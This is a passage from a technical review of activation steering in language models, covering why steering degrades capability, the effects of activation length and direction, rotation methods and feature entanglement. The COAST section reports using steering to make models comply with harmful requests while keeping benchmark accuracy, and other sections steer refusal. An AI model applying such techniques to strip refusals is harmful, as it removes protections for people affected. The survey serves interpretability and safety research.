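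Training seems to create this tolerance. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* found no stable regions in randomly initialised models. In trained models, a path between two prompts typically crossed a single border between regions, while hundreds or thousands of internal gates switched on or off along the way. A steered activation that has left its region may also be less tolerant of further disturbances, such as those from steering neighbouring tokens. Capability would then fall faster past a certain steering strength, though these experiments did not measure capability.

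Plateaus are not equally wide in every direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations at an early layer of six models without changing their length, so none of the effects they saw came from unusual length. They modelled the response to a displacement $v$ as

$$R(v) = F\left(\sum_i w_i\,|f_i \cdot v|^p\right)$$

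where $F$ is some function of the sum, the $f_i$ are candidate feature directions, and $w_i$ is the model's sensitivity to each. If $p = 2$, an even blend of two equally sensitive directions has the same effect as either one alone. If $p$ is larger, the blend has less effect and has to go further before the plateau ends.

The fitted exponent averaged 2.42 for differences of means and 2.03 for random directions, so the preference for features is detectable but small. At $p = 2.4$, an even blend needs a displacement only $2^{1/2 - 1/2.4} \approx 1.06$ times as large as a pure feature does. The paper takes this preference as a sign that the model corrects small errors while letting genuine features through. It also mentions another possibility, consistent with the off-distribution account, that later layers map small departures from the manifold back onto it.

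Either mechanism would help explain why weak steering is nearly harmless, in addition to the flat minimum of the loss. The layer where steering is applied would also matter, because plateaus become more pronounced as the number of layers between the disturbance and the measurement grows, as Shinkle and Heimersheim found in *Activation plateaus* (2025). Steering near the output leaves few layers to correct the disturbance, which might contribute to the incoherent text that some late-layer interventions produce.

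But these experiments measure every change in the later layers, including the change that a steering vector is supposed to cause, so activations can leave a plateau without damaging the model. To control the model at all, steering has to push activations off the plateau, far enough for the later layers to respond. Plateau widths alone can't show how much of that response is harmful.

### Does distance from normal activations predict the loss?

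The most informative experiment would compare many interventions of equal length and equal effect on the target behaviour, and test whether those that make the activations more unusual also reduce capability more. Varying the strength of a single vector is not enough, because the activations' distance from normal and the loss of capability would both grow with strength. None of the studies above ran a matched comparison of this kind. The nearest result is from Nguyen and colleagues, who found that accuracy correlates closely with squared change along non-target features, but that quantity measures disturbance to other features, not distance from normal activations.

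Other geometric measurements predict whether steering will change the target behaviour, but they don't show how much it will degrade general capability. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B. Steering worked more reliably when the activation differences from individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector.

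The missing experiment also requires a way to measure distance from normal activations. A common choice is to treat those activations as an elliptical cloud and measure how far a point is from the centre, relative to the cloud's width in that direction. *Genesis Steering* (2026) assumes an elliptical cloud in its proof of which steering direction is best. If the cloud is Gaussian, its centre counts as the most normal point. But the weekday activations form a loop with no real activations at its centre, and straight paths that passed near the centre gave some of the least natural answers. Luo and colleagues suggest a more flexible measure, their diffusion model's error on an activation, because similar errors are already used to detect atypical images. They have not yet tested it on activations.

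## Does it matter that steering changes the size of activations?

Adding a steering vector to an activation changes both its direction and its length, and either change can make the activation unusual. In the best controlled test so far, nearly all the damage came from the change in direction, and when that change was large, a somewhat longer activation did less harm. This result mostly contradicts several researchers who think steered activations do damage because they are too long for later layers, and who therefore recommend rotating an activation without changing its length.

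### What the next block receives

After an addition, the next normalisation layer shrinks the original content along with the added vector. If that vector has a relative dose of $\eta$ and is at right angles to the activation, the next block receives the original content at

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\eta^2}}$$

of its former size, which is 98% at a dose of 0.2, 71% at a dose of 1 and 32% at a dose of 3. All of the original content is still there, but the block's weights respond to how large each part of their input is. A feature at a third of its usual size may no longer be enough to switch on the parts of the MLP that depend on it. At very large doses almost nothing but the steering vector gets through, which is why the loss eventually levels off.

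The extra length does not cause this dilution, because a rotation that preserves length dilutes the original content just as much. If a rotation brings an activation to cosine $\gamma$ with the steering direction, the part at right angles to that direction shrinks to $\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ of the total length. At a cosine of 0.71 that is 71%, the same as for an added vector with a dose of 1. Both interventions leave the activation pointing the same way, so the next block receives identical input, and the only way to reduce the dilution is to turn the activation less.

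### What a longer activation does to later layers

Length starts to matter one step later. A block reads a normalised input, so its output is the same size however long the activation was. It then adds that output to the residual stream, which nobody has normalised, and a longer stream turns less in response. If $f_l$ stands for everything that layer $l$ adds, the update is roughly

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l\!\left(\frac{h_l}{\|h_l\|}\right)$$

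Now make every activation at one layer $\beta$ times as long, so that $h_l = \beta z_l$. Dividing the update by $\beta$ gives

$$z_{l+1} = z_l + \frac{1}{\beta}\, f_l\!\left(\frac{z_l}{\|z_l\|}\right)$$

The final normalisation layer discards the leftover factor of $\beta$, so multiplying all activations by $\beta$ has the same effect on the model's predictions as leaving them unchanged and multiplying everything later layers add by $1/\beta$. For example, making activations 20% longer is equivalent to scaling the later layers' contributions to 83% of their normal size.

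To see how this affects a steered activation, suppose the later layers together add a vector that is as long as the original activation and at right angles to everything else. The table shows the size of each part of the last layer's activation after normalisation. "Rescaled" means that the intervention shrinks the steered activation back to its original length before the later layers run.

| Intervention | Original content | Steering vector | Later layers |
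|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Dose 0.2, plain | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Dose 0.2, rescaled | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Dose 1, plain | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Dose 1, rescaled | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Dose 3, plain | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Dose 3, rescaled | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Plain addition weakens both the original content and the contribution of the later layers. Rescaling gives the later layers their full share back, but squeezes the original content further. At a dose of 0.2 the choice makes almost no difference. At higher doses it depends on which is worth more: the original content, or whatever the later layers compute from a distorted input. (In a real model, the later layers' additions are not at right angles to the rest and change with the input, so these numbers are only an illustration.)

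### The case for keeping length fixed

Vu and Nguyen developed Angular Steering, which rotates activations within a fixed plane, partly because an angle, unlike $\alpha$, does not need to be adjusted when activations differ in length between layers. They also argue that normalisation layers discard length, so the model must represent information in an activation's direction. That seems right, but it weakens the case against plain addition, because normalisation layers also discard the extra length that addition causes.

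Their own intervention avoids this difficulty because it rotates the activation just after each normalisation layer, at the input to every attention block and every MLP. Nothing corrects the activation's length between there and the block, so an intervention that lengthened it would give the block a larger input than it ever received in training. Keeping the length fixed prevents this. The placement also means that the intervention changes the residual stream only through what the blocks add to it, which may protect capability as much as the rotation does.

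Vu and Nguyen steered refusal in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They tested 36 positions around the circle, 10° apart, on six benchmarks cut down to 100 questions each. Accuracy mostly stayed close to that of the unsteered model and sometimes exceeded it, although differences of a few points mean little with so few questions. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, whose scores dropped on every benchmark between 160° and 280°. Vu and Nguyen attribute the drop to other features that share the steering plane, and suggest that smaller models are more prone to this. A change in activation length can't explain the drop, because the rotation keeps length constant.

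Those results come from an adaptive version, which rotates only activations that already point towards the refusal direction. When Vu and Nguyen rotated every activation, models with 7 billion parameters or more stayed coherent, but the two 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text at a wide range of rotation angles. Qwen2.5-3B mixed Chinese refusal phrases into its answers to English prompts. So steering can make a model incoherent even when it leaves the length of every activation unchanged.

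*Spherical Steering* (2026) also argues for rotation, along the shortest arc towards the steering direction. Its method raised average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks by more than 8 points over the baseline and beat CAA, without the loss of open-ended quality that often comes with addition. But the method also adjusts the steering strength for each input using a measure of confidence, so the comparison with addition doesn't isolate the effect of length.

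### A dispute about whether Angular Steering keeps length

The formula that Vu and Nguyen use in practice for Angular Steering preserves the length of activations. It removes the part of the activation inside the steering plane and puts back a vector of the same length at the target angle $\theta$. For example, if the part in the plane is $(0, 3)$ and the rest has length 4, the activation has length 5. Moving the part in the plane to 0° gives $(3, 0)$, and the length is still 5. *Selective Steering* claims in its first proposition that the formula distorts activation length and that the distortion builds up over layers, and it attributes the collapse of small models to this flaw. The claim is mistaken because the proof shows only that the activation changes when $\theta = 0$, and then infers that the length must have changed too. Nguyen and colleagues, whose own method also preserves length,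 describe Angular Steering as length-preserving.

The methods differ in two ways. First, Angular Steering rotates every activation *to* the angle $\theta$, while Selective Steering rotates each one *by* $\theta$. If two activations start at 30° and 90° in the plane and $\theta = 200°$, Angular Steering puts both at 200° and erases the difference between them, while Selective Steering puts them at 230° and 290°, still 60° apart. Second, Selective Steering acts only at layers where the average projections onto the feature direction have opposite signs for examples with and without the behaviour. Early layers, where the feature has barely emerged, usually fail this condition.

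With these changes, the results improved dramatically. The perplexity of the generated text stayed below a limit of 2.0 at every angle on all eight models, which ranged from 1 to 9 billion parameters, while both versions of Angular Steering often exceeded it on small models. In Gemma 2 2B, the share of repeated four-word sequences, averaged over all angles, fell from 82% with standard Angular Steering to 2%. (The sequences are strictly of tokens or words, depending on how the text is split.) The effect on grade-school arithmetic was just as large, with each method at the angle where it changed the target behaviour most:

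| Model | No steering | Angular Steering | Adaptive version | Selective Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88% | 0% | 85% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 70% | 0% | 8% | 69% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 0% | 93% | 93% |

Since all three interventions keep length fixed, these results suggest that the choice of layers and the form of the rotation matter a great deal, and that preserving length guarantees very little. An ablation in the paper is meant to isolate the effect of preserving length by comparing the two formulas at the same layers and $\theta$. But $\theta$ is the angle at which the activation ends up in one formula and the angle it rotates through in the other, and the experimenters chose its value to suit Selective Steering.

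The baseline results may also be unreliable. Standard Angular Steering ruined Gemma 2 9B here, whereas Vu and Nguyen found that it left models of that size coherent. For six of the eight models, plain addition and standard Angular Steering also have identical scores on all five benchmarks, which would be very unlikely if the two were separate interventions.

### A test that separates angle from length

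Aparin and Gaintseva designed their experiments to vary angle and length independently. They compared six interventions:

- plain addition of a fixed vector;
- plain addition, rescaled to the original length;
- matched addition, which sets the strength for each token so that every activation reaches the same cosine $\gamma$ with the steering direction;
- rotation to a fixed cosine $\gamma$, with length unchanged;
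- rotation by a fixed angle, with length unchanged;
- rotation to a fixed cosine, after which the length is multiplied by a factor $\beta$.

The experiments used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. Each steering direction was the difference in mean activation between the two sides of 256 pairs of texts. The interventions changed the activations at every token, three quarters of the way through the model. The capability measures were perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages and accuracy on 300 MMLU questions.

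Before steering anything, they checked where the concepts are represented by training simple linear classifiers to recognise each concept from the whole activation, from its direction alone or from its length alone. For sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, these classifiers were right 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4% of the time, respectively. For the other models and concepts too, discarding the length barely reduced accuracy, and length alone did little better than guessing. This supports the idea behind rotation, at least for concepts as simple as these.

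Comparing rotation to a fixed cosine with matched addition suggests that steering shouldn't preserve an activation's length. Both methods leave the activation pointing in the same direction, but rotation preserves its length while matched addition increases it, by a factor of 1.40 if the activation starts at right angles to the steering direction and ends at a cosine of 0.7. At low cosines, the two did about equally well on perplexity and MMLU. At high cosines, rotation had much higher perplexity and lost substantially more MMLU accuracy, while the effect on the target behaviour was similar on average.

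Aparin and Gaintseva then held the cosine fixed and varied only the length factor $\beta$. In the table, perplexity is a multiple of the unsteered model's, averaged over all models and datasets. The gain is the change in the target behaviour, in percentage points.

| Cosine γ | Perplexity, β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Gain, β = 1.0 | Gain, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.59 | 0.84 |
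| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 6.03 | 6.02 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | 6.72 | 7.33 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | 3.45 | 4.83 |

At a cosine of 0.7, the longest activations gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 runs, and lengthening activations by 20% cut average perplexity by a factor of 1.8. That was the largest increase tested, so the best length may be even greater.

At a cosine of 0.7, lengthening the activation lowers perplexity from 151.8 to 83.5 times its normal value, but the model is unusable either way. The increase in cross-entropy shrinks by only about an eighth, from about 5.0 to about 4.4. There is also little reason to choose a cosine of 0.7, since it changes the target behaviour less than a cosine of 0.3 does. At 0.3, which corresponds to a relative dose of about 0.31, lengthening the activation by 20% lowers perplexity by only about 1%.

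Length mattered somewhat more in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Lengthening the activations by 20% cut its perplexity from 19.2 to 11.2 times normal at a cosine of 0.5, and from 1.96 to 1.78 times normal at a cosine of 0.3. At cosines of 0.3 and above, this model also degraded more than the average model from the same turn, which is another reason to doubt that larger models are generally more robust to steering.

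Plain addition and rescaled plain addition also differ only in length, yet the paper describes their perplexity and steering effect as close at every strength, which fits this picture poorly. In a blog post about the work, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) say instead that rescaling made quality worse, which would agree better with the other results. Either way, rotation by a fixed angle did far more damage at high strength than rescaled addition, even though both preserve length.

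Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to how much each method turns different tokens' activations. A fixed vector turns a long activation less than a short one, while a rotation turns both equally. The first token may be especially important. Its activation in Llama and Qwen models is so long that a fixed vector hardly turns it, but a rotation turns it as far as any other. Attention heads often attend to the first token when nothing else in the text is relevant, so disturbing it could be harmful. The experiments don't separate the first token from the rest, so its role remains a guess.

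### Does a longer activation have more room?

Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize that an activation's length limits how much it can represent. On this view, when a strong rotation forces the target concept into an activation of fixed length, less of that length is left for everything else the token has to represent. A longer activation could hold the concept and still have room for the rest. The blog post presents this as one possible interpretation.

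A longer activation doesn't literally give the next block more room for information outside the steering direction. At a cosine of 0.7 with that direction, everything else makes up 71% of the normalised activation's length whether $\beta$ is 0.9 or 1.2. Any benefit from a longer activation has to come from the balance between the activation and what later layers add to it.

A modified version of the idea works. Rotation to a cosine of 0.7 shrinks the original content to about 71% of its former length, while the later layers still add as much as before. With $\beta = 1.2$ the original content is back to 86%, and with $\beta = 1.4$, which is equivalent to matched addition, it returns to its full length. This makes it larger relative to what the later layers add.

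The same arithmetic allows another explanation. Lengthening the activation by 20% is equivalent to scaling the later layers' additions to 83%. If those layers receive a badly distorted input, much of what they add may be wrong, and the model would do better if those additions counted for less. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter could keep the rotated activation at its original length but replace the later layers' additions with those from an unsteered run. If perplexity fell sharply, the later layers' mistakes would be the main problem. Otherwise, the shrunken original content would be the more likely cause.

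### How much harm does length do by itself?

The runs at a cosine of 0.1 nearly isolate the effect of length, because the activation hardly turns. Lengthening it by 20% raised perplexity from 1.10 to 1.12 times normal, about 2%. Turning it to a cosine of 0.7 at constant length multiplied perplexity by more than 150.

A 20% change in length is also not very unusual. At the layer where Aparin and Gaintseva intervened, the length of activations for generated tokens had a standard deviation of 11% to 16% of the mean in the Llama and Qwen chat models, and 21% in Gemma 2 9B. Adding a vector with a relative dose of 0.2 at right angles to an activation lengthens it by only 2%. So at ordinary steering strengths, the change in length is unlikely to be the cause of the damage.

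Changing an activation's direction also harms the model when its length stays fixed. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to a fixed cosine, then turned the remaining content by a further 0.2 radians (about 11°) without changing the length or the cosine. Perplexity rose by another 22% or 23%, and MMLU accuracy fell by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The MMLU drop is only about four answers out of 300, so the perplexity result is more reliable. Perplexity rose more when they turned the content towards directions in which activations naturally vary a lot than when they turned it towards random directions.

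Extra length could still do serious harm in two cases that these experiments don't cover. Adding a vector after a normalisation layer without rescaling passes the extra length directly into the block. And adding a vector three times as long as the activation makes the stream more than three times its normal length, which cuts the relative effect of every later layer to less than a third of normal. But at that strength, the original content reaches the next block at only 32% of its usual size, so the model would probably be impaired even if its activations had their normal length.

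## Does pushing one feature disturb others?

Most of the damage from steering comes from changing an activation's direction, so it matters which other features that change affects. Pushing an activation along one feature also moves others, partly because a model's features overlap and partly because most steering vectors contain several features. It is still uncertain how much of the capability loss this spillover causes. The few comparisons between meaningful and random directions of equal size fit feature entanglement better than the off-distribution explanation, but they cover only text prediction.

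### How small overlaps add up

Suppose a steering vector $v$ has length 1 and makes a cosine of $c$ with the direction $f$ of some other feature. Adding $\alpha v$ to an activation changes the reading of that feature by

$$f \cdot (h + \alpha v) - f \cdot h = c\,\alpha$$

so a feature with a cosine of 0.3 to the steering vector moves by $0.3\alpha$, almost a third as far as the target.

Most overlaps are far smaller. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. Training cannot do much better than chance here. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a known result that among $n$ directions in $d$ dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

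$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}}$$

which approaches $1/\sqrt{d}$ when features greatly outnumber dimensions. They found evidence of this crowding, called superposition, in four families of open language models.

A thousand features at random angles to the steering vector each move by about $0.016\alpha$. If the harm from each one grows with the square of its shift, the total is $1000 \times \alpha^2/4096$, or about $0.24\alpha^2$. The single feature with a cosine of 0.3 contributes only $0.09\alpha^2$. Many small overlaps can therefore do more harm together than one large overlap, and their combined harm is quadratic in $\alpha$, like the harm derived from a loss minimum.

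Chance overlap can't explain much of the damage at ordinary doses, because a model's own activations cause the same kind of interference. An activation of length $\|h\|$ shifts the reading of an unrelated feature by about $\|h\|/\sqrt{d}$, and steering adds a shift of about $\alpha/\sqrt{d}$. If the two shifts are independent, steering multiplies the average squared interference by $1 + \eta^2$, where $\eta = \alpha/\|h\|$ is the relative dose. The interference increases by 4% at a dose of 0.2 and doubles at a dose of 1. Since the model already works with the normal amount of interference, a 4% increase should have little effect.

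A model's nonlinear layers can also filter out weak interference, which allows its features to overlap, according to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026). If a block filters out readings below 0.1, a feature with an overlap of 0.016 doesn't respond until $\alpha$ exceeds 6. Such a filter would keep the damage curve flat for longer than a parabola and make it steeper afterwards.

Some overlaps, however, come from training rather than chance. Among a thousand random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine with the steering vector would be only about 0.05. A cosine of 0.3 therefore means that training placed two features close together, probably because they are related in the text the model learned from. If steering at moderate strengths disturbs capability through overlap, these learned overlaps are a more likely cause than chance ones.

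### Vectors that mix several concepts

The second kind of entanglement comes from the way researchers build steering vectors. A vector computed as a difference of means contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples. If the cheerful examples are also shorter and less formal than the others, the vector for cheerfulness will also make the model's responses shorter and less formal.

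Suppose a steering vector of length 1 is an equal mix of four features at right angles to one another, and only one of them is wanted. The vector's cosine with each feature is 0.5, so moving the target feature by 1 requires scaling the vector by $\alpha = 2$. The scaled vector has a squared length of 4, and the three unwanted features account for 3 of that. If damage is proportional to squared length, a vector containing only the target feature would move it just as far with a quarter of the damage.

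Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, separated such mixtures into parts. They ran medical texts and general instructions through a model, paired each activation from the medical texts with the most similar one from the general set, and took the difference between the two. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with only 16 directions on these differences. To find out what each direction did, they steered the model with it and had a language model describe the change. They removed directions that had no clear effect or duplicated another.

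At layer 20 of Qwen2.5 7B, the medical vector split into four parts: cell signalling and gene regulation, treatments and procedures, research findings, and diseases and their complications. Steering with the whole vector introduced themes ranging from immune signalling to the fuel consumption of heavy traffic. To measure consistency, Hiramatsu and colleagues compared descriptions of a vector's effect across 128 instructions. The average similarity was 0.205 for the whole vector and 0.329 for the parts. The parts were more consistent on average in seven of eight combinations of model, layer and dataset. In the eighth, the whole vector for unsafe text was already narrow and mostly represented cyberattacks.

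The filter explains some of this improvement, because it also made randomly chosen difference vectors more consistent. The parts do seem to be real components, though, since subtracting one from a mixed vector could change how the model behaved. Hiramatsu and colleagues ran no capability benchmarks, so it is unknown whether purer vectors do less damage. A consistent vector can still harm the text, and steering with the cell-signalling part sometimes produced repetitive gibberish.

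The wording of the examples also affects the vector. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt and found that they pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well. Each vector may combine a shared component for the behaviour with a component specific to its prompt format. Alternatively, several distinct directions may produce the same behaviour, in which case the vectors need not contain much that is irrelevant to it.

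### Off-target effects of single features

Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature also has side effects, even though these features don't come from contrasting two sets of examples and so should avoid this mixing. In 2024, Anthropic tested 29 features related to social bias and political views in Claude 3 Sonnet. As the steering factor for a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias rose from −5 to 5, the model's gender-bias score rose by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%, although the feature does not necessarily respond to text about age. Over the same range, a feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature specifically about immigration changed it by only 3.9 points.

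At steering strengths between −5 and 5, none of the 29 features significantly reduced accuracy on MMLU. So steering can change a model's answers on unrelated social and political questions without any visible loss of knowledge. Entanglement explains lost capability only if correct answers depend on the disturbed features. The SteerScope experiments suggest that they sometimes do, since reversing the vectors removed the small gains on MMLU.

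Preliminary tests at Anthropic found that prompts had off-target effects comparable to those of feature steering. Some spillover may come from associations the model has learned, such as between political views that often appear together, rather than from a flaw in the intervention. The measurements were noisy because the researchers estimated each probability from only ten sampled answers.

### Minimising the disturbance

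Nguyen and colleagues turned entanglement into a quantity that a steering method can minimise. In their method, COAST, $h$ is the original activation and $x$ the steered one, both rescaled to length 1. Steering changes the reading of a feature $f$ by $f^\top(x-h)$. The collateral damage is the average square of this change over all features other than the target:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f^\top(x-h)\right)^2\right] = (x-h)^\top \Sigma\,(x-h), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[ff^\top\right]$$

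Among all the activations that make a chosen cosine with the steering direction, COAST looks for the one with the least collateral damage.

For example, suppose the activation points along $e_2$, the steering direction is $e_1$, and the feature to protect is $0.3e_1 + 0.954e_3$, where $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ are at right angles. The shortest rotation to a cosine of 0.5 with the steering direction gives $0.5e_1 + 0.866e_2$, which raises the protected feature by 0.15. Moving to $0.5e_1 + 0.852e_2 - 0.157e_3$ reaches the same cosine but keeps the protected feature at zero, because the small push along $-e_3$ cancels the spillover. This correction only reduces the component along $e_2$ from 0.866 to 0.852. COAST balances many such corrections against each other.

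Nobody can list all of a model's features, so $\Sigma$ has to come from somewhere else. A sparse autoencoder could supply an approximate list, but researchers would have to train one for every layer, and simply adding up its features would ignore the fact that some tend to occur together. Nguyen and colleagues use ordinary activations instead. If an activation is roughly a weighted sum of features, $h \approx \sum_i c_i f_i$, then

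$$\mathbb{E}\left[hh^\top\right] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i c_i^2 f_i f_i^\top + \sum_{i \ne j} c_i c_j f_i f_j^\top\right]$$

The first sum gives more weight to features that are common or strong, and the second accounts for features that occur together. Averaging $hh^\top$ over 100,000 tokens of web text therefore estimates $\Sigma$ without identifying any features. But a feature's weight depends on how active it is in ordinary text, so a feature that matters only for organic chemistry would get almost no protection, even if every chemistry question depended on it.

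### How well COAST works

Nguyen and colleagues used COAST to make four models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, comply with harmful requests. They measured capability with 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. At the same rate of compliance, accuracy was up to 20 percentage points higher with COAST than with plain addition.

The close correlation between collateral damage and accuracy in Qwen2.5 14B is weak evidence for the choice of $\Sigma$. It came from plain addition and COAST at many strengths. For plain addition of a fixed vector, the formula gives

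$$(\alpha v)^\top \Sigma\,(\alpha v) = \alpha^2\, v^\top \Sigma v$$

which is $\alpha^2$ times a constant. Any other matrix would change only the constant, and multiplying a variable by a constant doesn't affect its correlation with anything. For these points, the correlation shows only that accuracy falls roughly in line with $\alpha^2$. A better test would compare different vectors at the same strength and check whether those with more collateral damage also reduce accuracy more.

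Comparing COAST with the shortest rotation towards the steering direction tests $\Sigma$ more directly, because that rotation weights all directions equally. The table shows averages over all steering strengths.

| Model | Success, shortest rotation | Success, COAST | Accuracy, shortest rotation | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
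| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

The two are nearly the same, so $\Sigma$ can't be responsible for most of the 20-point advantage over plain addition. Two other differences could explain it. First, all of the methods acted just after the normalisation layers, where plain addition lengthens the input to the next block and rotation does not. Second, plain addition pushed every token by the same amount, while COAST and the shortest rotation multiplied the chosen cosine by the absolute value of each activation's existing cosine with the steering direction. An activation that starts at a cosine of 0.2 can therefore end up only between 0.2 and −0.2, a turn of at most 23°, and tokens unrelated to the target feature hardly move.

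COAST may also have stayed too close to the shortest rotation. It starts from that rotation and improves it by gradient descent, but the experiments used only one step. If we ignore the constraints on length and cosine, one step with Nguyen and colleagues' settings corrects roughly 60% of the displacement along the most heavily weighted direction, but only about 0.6% along a direction with a hundredth of that weight. They prove that a continuous version of the procedure reaches the best solution, but one step could stop well short of it.

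### A few sensitive directions

The overlap between two directions also poorly predicts how much steering one will disturb the other. In Raj's transfer experiment, how much steering one behaviour changed another was almost unrelated to how closely their vectors aligned. One likely reason is that later layers amplify some directions much more than others.

Azizi and colleagues measured this amplification as the curvature of a loss along different directions. To clean up steering vectors, they estimated the 15 most sensitive directions from 12 prompts and subtracted each vector's component along them. This removed only 1% to 5% of each vector's squared length, and the cosine between the old and new vectors stayed above 0.974.

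Removing such a small part can matter because the damage to capability depends on curvature as well as length. Suppose 3% of a vector's squared length lies along directions with a curvature of 200 and the rest along directions with a curvature of 2. The weighted total is $0.03 \times 200 + 0.97 \times 2 = 7.94$. Removing the high-curvature part reduces it to 1.94, about a quarter of its original value. In the real models, the upper limit on curvature fell by a median factor of 4 across 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer.

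When the models wrote longer answers, the cleaned vectors also outperformed the original CAA vectors in all 25 settings tested, which covered sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. In one layer of Mistral 7B, the score for positive sentiment rose from 0.67 to 0.97. At a strength of 3 in Llama 3.1 8B, cleaning the vector reduced the difference between the steered and unsteered next-token distributions by a factor of three to four. The cleaned vectors therefore produced more of the target behaviour while changing the model's predictions less, which suggests that much of the original change was unnecessary. However, Azizi and colleagues didn't test whether cleaning the vectors also helps preserve knowledge or reasoning.

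Their claim that the sensitive directions reverse the intended behaviour is less well supported. Steering along those directions alone made an undesired word more likely than the target word on 53% to 100% of inputs, but random directions did the same on 60% to 86% of inputs in most settings. Removing too many directions can also make steering less effective. For sycophancy in Llama, subtracting 5 directions worked best, ahead of subtracting 25.

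These results may explain why $\Sigma$ adds so little to COAST. Azizi and colleagues compared the 15 most sensitive directions with the 15 along which activations vary most, and found that they aligned no better than two random sets. COAST protects most strongly the directions in which ordinary activations are large, but the model's output may not be most sensitive to those directions. However, Azizi and colleagues identified the sensitive directions from the probability of a single word on a dozen prompts, and the directions that matter most for answering MMLU questions could be different.

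### Random and learned vectors of equal length

Comparing the capability loss from learned and random vectors of the same length would help distinguish between the explanations. If the damage comes from leaving the normal region of activation space, a random vector should cause more damage. A learned vector is a difference between averages of real activations, so it is more likely to point in a direction in which activations ordinarily vary. If the damage comes from chance overlaps with a huge number of features, the two vectors should cause about equal damage. If it comes from overlaps with features that the model has placed close together, or from several concepts mixed into one vector, the learned vector should cause more.

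The nearest published test is an older one on GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters). In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pushed activations at layer 6 by equal distances in different directions, using about 2 million tokens of web text. Completely random directions changed the next-token predictions less than did differences between two real activations or sparse autoencoder features that were inactive in the text. Random directions drawn to match how real activations vary had almost the same effect as the real differences.

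Lee and Heimersheim measured the change in predictions with the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_z p(z)\log\frac{p(z)}{p_\alpha(z)}$$

where $p$ is the original distribution over next tokens and $p_\alpha$ the distribution after the push. If the original predictions match the true frequencies in the text, this is exactly the increase in cross-entropy. GPT-2 small is far from perfect, but the divergence should still roughly indicate how much worse it predicts ordinary text. By this measure, directions that the model uses are more harmful than arbitrary ones of the same length. Aparin and Gaintseva's rotations point the same way, since perplexity rose more when they turned activations towards directions of high natural variation than towards random ones.

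Both results count against the simplest off-distribution explanation, which predicts the opposite. They don't rule out a more careful version, because a push along a direction of high variation can still take an activation outside a curved region. They also don't distinguish a steering vector that mixes concepts from any other push in a direction the model uses.

Other experiments with random vectors do not settle the question because they mainly measured behaviour. Raj's random controls barely changed the target behaviour, but he did not test their effect on capability. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), random vectors of the same length as a learned vector for using analogies left a quality score for Gemma 2 9B at about 3.22, while the learned vector raised it to 3.94. The random vectors evidently did not ruin the text, but the score does not measure knowledge or arithmetic.

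*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) appears at first to contradict the GPT-2 result. The study steered four models towards one task and measured their performance on eleven, including arithmetic, translation and multiple-choice questions. When the target was step-by-step reasoning, learned directions harmed performance across these tasks less than random directions did. For two other targets, both concerned with refusal, the comparison varied by model.

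Hsu and colleagues tuned the strength for each direction to get the best performance on the target task, so the vectors did not have equal lengths. A random direction has little effect on behaviour, so it may need a much larger push. Suppose a learned vector is ten times as effective per unit of length and does four times as much damage at equal length. To match its effect, the random vector must be ten times as long. If damage grows with the square of length, the random vector then does 100 times as much damage as before, or 25 times as much as the learned one. A learned vector can therefore change behaviour with less damage than a random one, even if it does more damage at equal length.

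A fair test would measure cross-entropy and written arithmetic using learned vectors, completely random vectors, and random vectors that match the natural variation of activations, all of the same length. If learned vectors did more damage than the matched random ones, the extra damage would come from the particular concepts in them, and removing the unwanted concepts should help even without shortening the vector. If the two did equal damage, removing those concepts would still help, but only by allowing a shorter vector.

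## Do deleting a direction and editing representations cost as much as adding a vector?

Deleting a single direction usually does little harm to a model's general capability, because it removes only the activation's existing component along that direction, which is limited. The damage can become severe when researchers delete many directions or delete at every layer. Learned edits can change activations enormously on a chosen topic and very little elsewhere, so average test scores barely change even when the model loses most of its knowledge of closely related topics. In each case, the damage seems to depend on how much the intervention changes activations on ordinary text, and on how much later layers rely on the parts it changes.

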